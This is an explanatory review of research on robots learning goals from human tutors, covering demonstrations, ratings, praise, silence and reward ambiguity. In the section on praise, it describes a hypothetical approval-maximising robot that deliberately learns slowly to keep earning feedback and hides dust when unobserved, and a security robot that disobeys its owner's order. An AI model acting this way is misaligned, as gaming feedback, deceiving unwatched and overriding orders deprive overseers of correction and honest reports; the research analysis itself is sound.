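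In the 2020 work, human observers watched single demonstrations of the same paths on the coloured grid and judged which colours were safe. Seeing a path from someone who was trying to teach raised the odds of a correct judgement by about half. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by only about 14%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the tutor's behaviour rather than from the observers' knowledge that it was meant to teach.

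### Two simulated robots and 35 goals

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested both teaching and learning with two simulated Fetch robots, a tutor and a learner, and three coloured blocks. A goal is a list of nine yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which are on top of others. Thirty-five such arrangements are physically possible, including stacks and pyramids. The learner infers the goal by inverse planning, using its own policy for the action probabilities, as Verma and Rao's maze learner did.

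The researchers trained each tutor before it taught. A naive tutor learned to reach all 35 goals by ordinary reinforcement learning. A pedagogical tutor learned the same way, but each time it reached its goal, it also tried to infer that goal from its own movements, as an observer would, and received an extra point if it was right. It therefore learned to favour movements from which an observer with a similar policy could infer the goal.

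With this extra point, the pedagogical tutor could identify its own goal from its movements 95.6% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the naive tutor. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, the naive tutor's demonstrations of the two goals achieved the same arrangement in 64% of cases, compared with 9% for the pedagogical tutor's.

Then, in each round of the learner's training, the tutor chose a goal the learner had already come across and demonstrated it. The learner guessed the goal, and the tutor told it whether the guess was right. If so, the learner kept the demonstration to train on. Either way, it then tried to reach the goal it had guessed and received a point from the environment for each pair of blocks in the right relation.

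Half of the learners were literal and half were what the researchers call pragmatic. Unlike the pragmatic learner in *Communication in Action*, this one has no model of a tutor who is trying to teach. It gives itself an extra point when it can recognise its own goal from its own successful attempt. This encourages it to act differently for different goals, which makes its policy more useful for telling the tutor's goals apart.

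In the table, inference accuracy is the share of test demonstrations whose goal the learner identified. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Tutor and learner | Inference, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Inference, 1,000 per goal | Goals reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
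| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the best pair had more than twice the inference accuracy of a naive tutor with a literal learner. Changing the learner helped more than changing the tutor. A pragmatic learner with a naive tutor reached 84.8% of goals, while a literal learner with a pedagogical tutor reached 62.7%. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, all four pairs reached more than 93% of the goals, so the main benefit is needing fewer demonstrations. Even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations in total, far more than a person would give. With ten per goal, no pair mastered all the goals.

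The team also trained a separate neural network to identify the goal of each demonstration. With 100 pedagogical demonstrations per goal, the network was right 46.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for Bayesian inference. With 1,000, the figures were 82.0% and 84.7%. Using the learner's policy for inference seems to help most when labelled examples are scarce.

### Where success entered the experiment

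The tutor confirmed or rejected every guess these learners made about the goal, and the environment scored every attempt, so the learners were not inferring goals from behaviour alone. A learner could train on a demonstration only if the tutor confirmed its guess, and each demonstration it kept carried a fixed reward of four points, one more than the environment's maximum.

In comparisons by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a learner that received the environment's reward but no demonstrations still reached 90% of the goals, in roughly twice the training time. This suggests that demonstrations mostly made learning faster. A learner that trained only on demonstrations and discarded its own attempts reached 6.2% of the goals, even though its guesses were confirmed.

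A third variant comes closest to teaching without an external reward. It used the original form of the SQIL algorithm, which assigns a reward of 1 to everything in a demonstration and 0 to everything the learner does itself. With pedagogical demonstrations, a pragmatic learner inferred the right goal 59.1% of the time and reached 73.8% of the goals. The environment gave no reward for the learner's own attempts, but the tutor still confirmed its guesses, so the result supports the weak version of learning without a reward and does not test the strong one. The tutor had also learned its skills from the environment's reward, though a human tutor would have learned hers elsewhere.

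### When the learner wrongly assumes it is being taught

The simulated tutor and learner had the same body and the same method of inference. A robot in a home cannot be sure that a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to take a teacher's demonstration literally or to assume that someone who is just doing the task is teaching.

A path across a lawn illustrates the problem. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed but not whether the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply walking somewhere uses it half the time, whereas a person who is teaching always uses it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone on the pavement. A literal learner, which assumes the person is simply walking, raises its belief that the grass is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.67. A pragmatic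 learner, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have stepped on it if it were allowed. If the person was only walking home, the pragmatic learner may now be certain of a rule that does not exist. A literal learner watching a real teacher would only be less sure than it could be.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in any game where the tutor and the learner share the same payoff U. Writing the tutor first and the learner second,

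U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(doing, literal) ≥ U(doing, pragmatic)

The proof combines three inequalities. With a teaching tutor, a pragmatic learner does at least as well as a literal one, because it is by definition the best response to that tutor. A literal learner does at least as well with a teaching tutor as with one who is only doing the task. With a tutor who is only doing the task, a literal learner does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that tutor. A learner that wrongly assumes no teaching therefore never does worse than one that wrongly assumes teaching.

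Milli and Dragan tested whether a pragmatic learner does better than a literal one when people are trying to teach. They used the coloured-tile demonstrations from the 2016 experiment and counted how often each learner's best guess among the eight reward functions was right. With people who were trying to teach, the literal learner did slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant. A pragmatic learner watching people who were just doing the task did worst, as predicted. With simulated tutors who followed the teaching model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one, as the theory predicts. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in ways that hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

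One difference between real teachers and the model is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the doing model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's barely changed. The pragmatic learner would still have been ahead at 90%, so variation between people explains only part of the result. The other differences between real teachers and the model are unknown.

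The researchers also gave the pragmatic learner a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's actions far better than either alone but did no better at identifying the rewards. They give a small mathematical example in which a model that predicts demonstrations better is worse at recovering the goals behind them. In that example, the better predictor matches the demonstrators' behaviour exactly, but it recovers their goals less accurately because the learner assumes that two goals are equally common when one occurs twice as often. The eight reward functions in the human data were equally common, so that assumption cannot explain the result there.

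### Goals that a literal learner cannot be taught

The case for a literal learner is that it makes fewer serious mistakes about people who are not teaching. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that, because of this caution, some tutors have no way to make a literal learner understand them.

Their example is a shared building task. A tutor and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the tutor first. The finished shape should have either two blocks at the side of the stack, or one at the side and one on top. A tutor who wants two at the side must put hers at the side. One who wants the other shape can start with either block, so a literal learner expects her to choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior belief in the two-at-the-side shape is b, then after seeing the tutor place a block at the side its belief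 is

2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the belief is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The tutor cannot do any better, because whenever b is below one third, the belief stays below one half whatever she chooses.

A pragmatic learner resolves this by considering that a tutor who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top, because that move can't be misread. If she puts it at the side instead, the learner infers that she wants two at the side. The robot's belief approaches certainty as the tutor becomes more reliable, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate.

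That argument depends on the tutor knowing or guessing the convention. A tutor who wants one block on top, and does not think about how the robot will interpret her move, places her block at the side half the time. When she does, the pragmatic robot completes the wrong shape, whereas a literal robot with b = 0.2 would have built the right one. The pragmatic robot always builds what a careful tutor wants, but the literal robot is safer with careless tutors. The results are proofs and simulations for two candidate shapes, so they do not show how often real people would find the convention.

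### Inferring how each person teaches

A robot need not choose one assumption for everybody. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, treat the tutor's teaching style φ as another hidden quantity, which the robot estimates together with the goal:

P(g, φ | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g, φ) × P(g, φ)

In the simplest example, a robot sorts ten screws into short and long. In each round the tutor points at one short screw, and the robot sorts the rest. Some tutors point at the longest screw that still counts as short, which marks the boundary. Others point at any short screw. If the robot mistakes the second kind of tutor for the first, it will put the boundary too low.

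Suppose the screws have lengths from 1 to 10, every boundary is equally likely, both styles are equally likely and nobody makes mistakes. The tutor points at screw 6, then points again in the next round.

| Screws the tutor has pointed at | Belief that she marks the boundary | Belief that 6 is the longest short screw |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 6, then 6 again | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 6, then 3 | 0 | 0.32 |

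If the tutor points at the same screw twice, the robot concludes that she is marking the boundary, because someone choosing at random would be unlikely to repeat the choice. If she points at screw 3 instead, the robot learns that she is not marking the boundary, and it also withdraws much of what it had concluded from her first choice. A robot with a fixed assumption about her teaching style could not make that correction.

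Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 tutors whose choices included some noise. The robot that inferred each tutor's style made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed a single style or kept a fixed mixture of the two. In one test, the robot began by expecting half of the tutors to mark the boundary, but 90% did. Over repeated rounds, its performance still approached that of an ideal robot that knew each tutor's style.

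A larger simulation used an 8×8 grid in which the robot had to infer the weights of up to 16 features. Here the style was a number between −1 and 1. At one extreme the tutor steered her demonstration towards squares with low reward, and at the other towards squares with high reward. At 0 she followed the usual Boltzmann rule. With 100 simulated tutors in each of nine conditions, the robot that inferred the style always lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme. It kept this advantage when some of the tutor's actions were completely random, even though its model did not allow for this.

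The robot received no score in these simulations, so it learned entirely from the tutor's behaviour. But the grid simulation left out the most important comparison, a robot that assumes a style of 0. This is the ordinary literal learner, which Milli and Dragan found so hard to beat. All the tutors were simulated, and apart from the added noise, they used styles on the robot's list.

Losey and O'Malley published their method in February 2019, a month before Milli and Dragan's paper, so it was not a direct reply. In their introduction, Milli and Dragan consider a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is, and report that this makes no difference. However, the test they describe appears to use the same mixture of teaching and doing for every person, so we still don't know whether inferring each person's style would help with their human data. In *Communication in Action*, a model observer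 that was initially uncertain whether it was being taught gave a higher probability of teaching to people in the showing group, so the demonstrations contain some evidence of style.

Inferring the style also becomes harder if it changes during the lesson. Losey and O'Malley assume that each tutor's style is constant and unaffected by what the robot does, though they suggest that the robot could give older evidence less weight. But a cooperative tutor reacts to what the robot seems to have understood. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) found that people who watch a robot learn form views about its goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. According to the study, people may teach in ways that hold the robot back if those views are wrong. For example, a tutor who wrongly thinks the robot has already understood that red should stay apart may go back to moving the blue block.

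## Can a learner use praise and other signals without treating them as reward?

A tutor watching a robot try to build her tower may say "good", frown at a fallen block or say nothing. The robot can turn each reaction into a number and look for behaviour that gets the highest total. Or it can treat the reaction as evidence of what she wants, as inverse planning does with her movements. The two approaches have different aims, even though they often lead to the same tower.

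### Teaching a robot with stars

Maximising approval can work well even when the tutors know nothing about the algorithm. In an experiment at Bielefeld University, 26 people aged 19 to 70, with little or no experience of robots, taught a children's game to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper held a cup with a ball hanging from it on a string and had to swing the ball into the cup. After each attempt, the tutor gave it one to five stars on its tablet, and the software searched for movements that earned high ratings. In 15 comparison sessions, a hand-written rule scored the attempts instead. Two cameras measured the distance between ball and cup as the ball fell past the cup, and smaller distances scored better.

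The researchers taught Pepper a starting movement by guiding its arm, but this movement swung the ball too far. The software varied it at random to produce ten attempts, ranked them using a cost function, adjusted the movement towards the better ones, and repeated the process for a total of 80 attempts.

The two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the five measures compared, which included whether the final movement succeeded and how many attempts came before the first success. With so few sessions, the test could have missed a moderate difference, but the stars were a workable substitute for an engineered measurement. The robot learned a successful movement in 17 of the 26 sessions with stars, settled too early on a poor one in six, and failed altogether in three. It also failed in two of the 15 camera sessions.

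The results depended heavily on how people rated the attempts. All 15 tutors who said they rated the distance between ball and cup were successful. The four who said they compared each attempt with the previous one all ended up with a robot that settled too early. Comparative ratings can rank attempts in the wrong order. A 28-pixel miss that follows a 40-pixel miss might earn four stars, while a 25-pixel miss that follows a 20-pixel miss earns only two.

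Comparisons are still useful if the software is designed to use them. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022) used the same game to compare star ratings with choices between two attempts. The robot learned faster from the choices, and a follow-up study attributed the difference to how well people gave each kind of feedback.

In the star-rating sessions, the cameras only recorded the results for the researchers, so the robot received no external reward. But it received evaluative feedback on every attempt and never inferred a goal. Success had also influenced the setup, because the researchers had adjusted the starting movement and the amount of random variation by hand so that the robot could learn in a reasonable time.

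### When earning praise and doing the task come apart

In the Pepper experiment, pleasing the tutor and doing what she wanted were unlikely to conflict, because she saw every attempt, had to rate each one and could not stop early. *A social learning formalism* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) describes what can happen without these conditions.

A robot that maximises praise does better by learning slowly if the tutor stops giving feedback once the robot seems to know the task. Suppose she gives one point for a correct placement, takes one away for a wrong placement, and stops after five correct placements in a row. A robot that learns immediately collects five points, whereas one that deliberately makes every fifth placement wrong gains three points per five placements for as long as she keeps giving feedback, or 60 points over 100 placements.

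The other problem is that the tutor can only judge what she notices. A cleaning robot may be uncertain whether its owner wants a clean flat or only one that looks clean. A robot that maximises approval should sweep the dust under the rug while she is out of the room, whereas one designed to learn her preferences should do it in front of her, because her reaction will show which she wants. The second robot should also point out anything it may have broken, even though this will probably lower its rating.

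The two aims coincide if the tutor knows everything relevant, judges absolute performance and never tires of giving feedback. Real people often don't meet these conditions. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people gave more praise than criticism from the start, before the learner was performing well, and sometimes rewarded a failure as encouragement. They also cite an online chat agent whose users tended to stop rewarding it once it reliably did what they expected.

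### The meaning of a signal as a hypothesis

Cederborg and Oudeyer propose treating anything that might reveal the tutor's wishes as a source of information rather than as reward, including demonstrations, ratings, speech, tone of voice, facial expressions, gaze and brain activity. None of these has a fixed meaning. For example, a learning algorithm that maximises button presses rests on the unstated hypothesis that the tutor presses the button according to how good the result is. She might instead be comparing the latest attempt with the previous two, or with the best she has ever seen.

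The learner can test such hypotheses because they predict different reactions. Let u be what the tutor wants, m a hypothesis about how she gives feedback, and f the feedback she gives after action a in state s. In the simpler versions of the formalism, the learner updates its beliefs about both unknowns together:

P(u, m | s, a, f) ∝ P(f | s, a, u, m) × P(u) × P(m)

The probability of feedback can also depend on what happened earlier. Losey and O'Malley's robot used the same kind of calculation to infer a tutor's demonstration style.

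Suppose a robot stacks one block on another and the tutor says "good". The robot then takes the block off and stacks it again in exactly the same way, and she says nothing. The robot considers two tasks and two ways of giving praise, all equally likely at first. It assumes she speaks with probability 0.9 when a hypothesis implies she should and 0.1 otherwise.

| Task | When she praises | Probability of "good", then silence | Belief afterwards |
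|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | After every right move | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Tower | Only after an improvement | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Row | After every right move | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Row | Only after an improvement | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The robot's belief in the tower rises from 0.50 to 0.83. If it had assumed that she praises every right move, the two reactions would have cancelled out and left its belief at 0.50.

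A robot can also use a source it understands fairly well to interpret others. Suppose 90% of a tutor's evaluations are correct, and the rest are wrong because something blocked her view. With enough evaluations, the robot can still learn the task. It can then review its record to identify the wrong evaluations and learn which camera images of the scene accompany them. In the next task, it can give her evaluations less weight when her view seems blocked. Even if it does this imperfectly, it can do better than if it trusted every evaluation equally.

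However, Cederborg and Oudeyer present a formalism and sketches of algorithms, with no experiment to show how well a robot would do this. A designer also has to supply the initial hypotheses. When two combinations of task and interpretation predict the same signals, the learner can only weight them by its prior.

The formalism allows a robot to use evaluative feedback but does not require it. A robot that learns only from demonstrations and gaze could satisfy the strong version of learning without a reward, while one that also interprets ratings could satisfy only the weak version.

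### What the tutor would want if she knew more

A robot that is not trying to maximise approval needs another standard of success. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose the tutor's informed preferences. They imagine a version of the tutor who knows and understands everything she would consider relevant to the robot's choice. The robot should do whatever this informed version would think best for the real tutor. For example, the tutor may be delighted with her clean flat but not know that the noise disturbed the neighbours. If she would object on finding out, the robot should clean more quietly.

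Their main example is a security robot whose owner, Steve, hopes to film his enemy Bill breaking in. A masked burglar arrives, clearly much taller than Bill, and the robot hides and sends video. Steve orders it to move forward and film Bill's face, and gives it a large negative rating for hiding. But the robot is expensive, and the burglar would probably steal it. If Steve would prefer it to stay hidden once he knew these facts, hiding is the right action despite the order and the rating.

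The standard refers to what is best for the real Steve because his needs differ from those of his informed version, who already knows that the burglar is not Bill. If the real Steve could learn this only from a closer picture, that picture might be worth more to him than the robot.

Cederborg and Oudeyer acknowledge that this standard cannot be measured. They begin with simplified settings in which the tutor has a definite utility function, so an experimenter could calculate the expected utility of the robot's policy. They then remove the simplifications one at a time. With a real person in an ordinary environment, there is "no way of obtaining a number representing the level of success". They argue that a measurable standard would only hide the difficulty, since someone would still have to judge whether it was the right standard. For example, a robot scored on minimising dust could get a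 perfect score by burning down the building.

That is a fair objection to simple scores, but without a measure, an experimenter cannot show that one robot satisfies informed preferences better than another except by using some simpler test. The standard also permits a robot to disobey an explicit order because of what it thinks its owner would want. If the robot has misjudged the burglar's height, it will ignore Steve's order even though it needs that correction.

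### What silence can mean

Experiments are easier when the tutor has a definite task in mind and only her feedback habits are unknown. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied when people choose to give no feedback, a habit that most algorithms ignore. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and nothing after mistakes, so their silence suggests a mistake, but silence from a trainer who only criticises suggests that the behaviour was correct.

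Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise criticises it. Allowing for her errors,

P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋). If she judges better than chance, silence is therefore uninformative only when she is equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions.

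Suppose a block could go in four places, and the tutor is equally likely to want any of them. The robot tries one, starting with a belief of 0.25 that it is the right place. The table uses an error rate of 5% and silence probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9.

| Tutor's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Belief after praise | Belief after silence | Belief after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually reacts to everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
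| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

Praise and criticism have the same effect whatever the tutor's habit, because their reliability depends only on ε. The meaning of silence can vary widely with that habit. The model also assumes that a silent tutor saw the action and chose not to comment, so a robot should not use the model to interpret silence when she has left the room.

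The team's first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), makes these updates for each situation the learner encounters and then takes the action most likely to be right. Someone has to tell it the trainer's habits. The second, I-SABL, infers them. Once praise and criticism have shown which actions are right in some situations, it can check whether the trainer tended to stay silent after the right actions or the wrong ones. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

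α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

where the counts are for that action in that situation. The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. The algorithm alternates between estimating these weights and revising its policy until the policy stops changing.

### Training a cartoon dog

Loftin and colleagues tested the algorithms with people who trained a cartoon dog on a screen. Rats approached from 12 positions, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each position. The trainers pressed keys to reward or punish the dog, and stopped when they thought it had learned the task or never would.

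In the first study, 71 of 126 participants finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. This result favours treating feedback as evidence, but SABL also had the advantage of counting only the last key press after each move, which let people correct a slip. The other algorithms added up all the presses. The result provides no evidence about silence, because the team had set SABL to assume that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, so it ignored silence.

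The second study is a better test of whether interpreting silence helps. It compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two learned half or three-quarters of the task about equally fast. I-SABL moved ahead only later, as one would expect if it first needed some praise and criticism to work out the trainer's habits.

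How much a robot gains from interpreting silence depends on who is teaching. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* on two studies for which they deliberately recruited dog trainers. Trainers relied mainly on reward in 125 of 227 sessions and mainly on punishment in only six. Paid online workers training the same cartoon dog gave frequent feedback for both right and wrong actions in 85% of sessions, and relied mainly on reward in only 14%.

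A teacher's habits can also change during a lesson. In the first study, about 7% of sessions began with mostly reward and ended with frequent reward and punishment. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only random ones as the dog improved. His silence initially meant a mistake but later meant very little. The model assumes fixed habits, so I-SABL would misinterpret some of this behaviour.

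The team also simulated trainers in a 15×15 grid, where the learner had to identify the correct task from 192 candidates. Each task combined a goal square with a rule about which obstacles to avoid. The table shows the average number of steps the learner took to identify the task.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL expecting frequent feedback | SABL expecting mostly reward | SABL expecting mostly punishment |
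|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives frequent feedback | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed with the last two trainers, but misinterpreting it was far worse. With the trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals, because the trainer had less to criticise as the learner improved. These simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the savings with real trainers would probably be smaller.

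None of these learners received an external reward, and in the grid the environment gave no signal even when they reached the goal. But the trainer judged their actions throughout. Her silence was part of that judgement, since it was informative only because she could have reacted. SABL and I-SABL therefore support the weak version of learning without a reward.

### When the robot does not know the words

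Loftin and colleagues' learners knew which key meant reward and which meant punishment, but a home robot may have a tutor who speaks another language or expresses approval in her own way. The usual solution is a calibration session in which she produces each signal on request. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, showed in computational tests that a learner can instead work out the task and the meaning of unknown spoken words together.

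The method relies on consistency. Suppose the robot considers only a tower and a row, and hears two sounds it doesn't know, "ba" and "ko".

| Robot's move | Sound | Meaning if she wants a tower | Meaning if she wants a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks a block | "ba" | Right | Wrong |
| Puts a block beside another | "ko" | Wrong | Right |
| Drops a block on the floor | "ko" | Wrong | Wrong |

After the first two moves, the sounds fit either task, but with opposite meanings. The third move rules out the row, because "ko" would then have meant "right" once and "wrong" once. If the teacher wants a tower, it has meant "wrong" both times. The robot can now identify the task and the meaning of both sounds.

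Real signals are noisier than this. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, represent each signal as a list of measurements, for example from a recording of brain activity. For each candidate task, the learner labels all the past signals as that task implies. It then sets one signal aside, learns from the others what "right" and "wrong" look like, and checks how well this predicts the one it set aside. It repeats this for every signal and multiplies the results:

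score(g) = p(e₁ | s₁, a₁, g, θ₋₁) × … × p(eₙ | sₙ, aₙ, g, θ₋ₙ)

Here eᵢ is the signal after action aᵢ in state sᵢ, and θ₋ᵢ is what the learner has inferred about the signals from all of them except eᵢ. Assuming the wrong task mixes up the labels, which makes the predictions worse. When one task scores sufficiently higher than every other, the learner accepts and performs it. It can then use the labels from that task to learn the next one faster.

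The learner must also choose actions that help it tell the candidate tasks apart. If a robot only stacked blocks and put them side by side, and each of these moves was right under both tasks or wrong under both, it would learn what the teacher's words meant but not which task was intended. Grizou and colleagues therefore direct the learner towards actions expected to draw different signals depending on the task, taking into account its uncertainty about both the task and the signals' meanings. In tests with synthetic data and previously recorded brain signals, the learner needed to consider both uncertainties to plan efficiently.

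The learner still has to know a lot in advance. Its list of tasks must include the right one, and it must be able to work out which actions suit each task. It must also know how many meanings the signals can have (two in the 2014 work, correct and incorrect), and each signal's meaning must stay the same. A tutor who sometimes says "ba" to encourage a struggling robot would make the right task look less consistent. And if every action that was correct for one task on the list was incorrect for another, and vice versa, no amount of feedback would let the robot tell the two tasks apart unless it already had some idea what one of the sounds meant.

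On his project page, Grizou describes an early demonstration similar to the block tower, in which a pick-and-place robot had to identify the arrangement of cubes its user had in mind. When the signals mean "correct" and "incorrect", the tutor is still judging each action, so the robot can still learn from evaluative feedback even though it has to decode what she says. In the 2013 work, however, the unknown words could also be guidance, such as "go left", with which the tutor tells the robot what to do next without judging what it has done. A robot that learned from guidance alone would satisfy the strong version of learning without a reward, provided the tutor did not also confirm its guess about the task.

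## When does behaviour fail to reveal the intention behind it?

A learner cannot always tell from feedback which of two tasks its tutor has in mind, and demonstrations have a similar limit. Several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and a robot then cannot choose between them however long it watches. Sometimes the choice makes no difference to what the robot should do, but in other cases the robot would build a tower under one reward function and prevent one from being built under another.

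### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised this problem in 2000, when they first formalised inverse reinforcement learning. In the simplest example, the reward is zero everywhere, so all policies earn the same total and are all optimal, including the tutor's. A learner that assumes its tutor acts optimally can therefore explain anything she does by supposing that she wants nothing. The Boltzmann rule excludes this explanation for a tutor who keeps building towers, because a tutor with no preferences would choose at random.

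Other ambiguities survive the Boltzmann rule. Let Φ be a function that gives each state a number, which can be anything. Potential-based shaping turns a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The tutor gains a discounted Φ for each state she enters and loses the same amount when she leaves it. These gains and losses cancel, leaving only −Φ for the starting state. She cannot change where she started, so her best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this result holds whatever the environment's dynamics.

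Suppose there are only two states, a heap of blocks and a standing tower, and γ is 0.9. At each step the tutor can leave the blocks as they are or switch them to the other state. Setting Φ to 0 for the heap and −10 for the tower turns the builder's reward, shown below, into the toppler's.

| What happens in the step | Builder's reward | Toppler's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The heap stays a heap | 0 | 0 |
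| The heap becomes a tower | 1 | −8 |
| The tower stays up | 1 | 2 |
| The tower becomes a heap | 0 | 10 |

Two people can want different things and still behave identically. A builder likes having a tower on the table, while a toppler dislikes building and loves knocking towers down. When a tower is standing, keeping it is worth 10 to the builder, and knocking it down and rebuilding it is worth 9. For the toppler, the values are 20 and 19. When there is only a heap, building at once is worth 10 to either of them, and waiting a step is worth 9. The Boltzmann rule depends only on the difference between the values of the available actions, which is 1 in every case, so the two would even make the same mistakes equally often.

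### Which ambiguities are harmless?

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which reward functions a learner cannot tell apart, even with unlimited demonstrations. Under the Boltzmann rule, these are reward functions that differ only by shaping or by moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither change affects how the reward function ranks policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot acts in the same environment with the same discount factor.

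A learner that assumes its tutor is perfectly optimal can infer less about the tutor's intention. At best it can identify the optimal policies, but it usually cannot rank the others. For example, a robot that has seen only perfect six-block towers, and can stack only four blocks itself, could not infer whether a short tower is better than none.

The harmless ambiguities become harmful when the setting changes. Suppose the robot has learned the toppler's reward but plans with γ = 0.7. Keeping the tower earns a total discounted reward of 2/(1 − 0.7), or about 6.7, while knocking it down earns 10 at once. The robot therefore knocks the tower down, whereas with the builder's reward it would have kept it. It then leaves the heap, because rebuilding would lose more reward than it would earn.

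Shifting reward from one outcome to another causes problems when the robot's actions turn out differently from the tutor's. Suppose a block stays where the tutor puts it 90% of the time. A reward of 1 if it stays and 0 if it slips averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 if it stays and 9 if it slips. For a robot whose blocks slip half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5, and under the second reward function the robot would get more reward by letting blocks slip more often.

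Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. They proved that after any change in the dynamics, however small, some of the reward functions that fit the tutor's behaviour are nearly opposite to each other in the new setting. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens. These are worst-case results, and they allow for reward functions that no person would have. A sensible prior would make the toppler's reward very improbable, so the robot would usually guess right. But it would be relying on the prior, because the demonstrations fit both rewards.

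### A tutor who fails at everything she wants

In these examples the learner knew how the tutor turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. A planner, in their terms, turns a person's reward function into her policy. A learner that sees only the policy has to infer both the planner and the reward, and very different pairs fit the policy equally well.

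| What the tutor wants | How she plans | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| A tower | Picks the best action | Build towers |
| No tower | Picks the worst action | Keep the blocks apart |
| Nothing | Builds towers whatever she wants | Anything |

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed policy. A robot that took all of these reward functions seriously could not protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever policy it followed, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the largest loss possible.

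More demonstrations don't help, because every pair predicts the same next move. When two hypotheses have identical likelihoods, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the robot initially treats a competent tower-lover as 99 times as probable as an incompetent tower-hater, that ratio will be the same after a thousand towers. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about this argument, points out that such a tie between scientific theories doesn't matter in practice, because both theories make the same predictions. A robot that only copied its tutor could also ignore the tie, but one that pursues the inferred goal by its own means has to choose between the hypotheses.

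Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do to break ties, does not reveal which intention is behind the behaviour. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a little extra code, so the explanation that the teacher is competent and loves towers is about as complex as the explanation that the teacher is incompetent and hates them.

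The simplest explanations of a tutor's behaviour are useless because they don't reveal what she wants. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, and "she does this whatever she wants" adds almost nothing to that. A realistic explanation must also describe her biases. For example, in an experiment cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of those people would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

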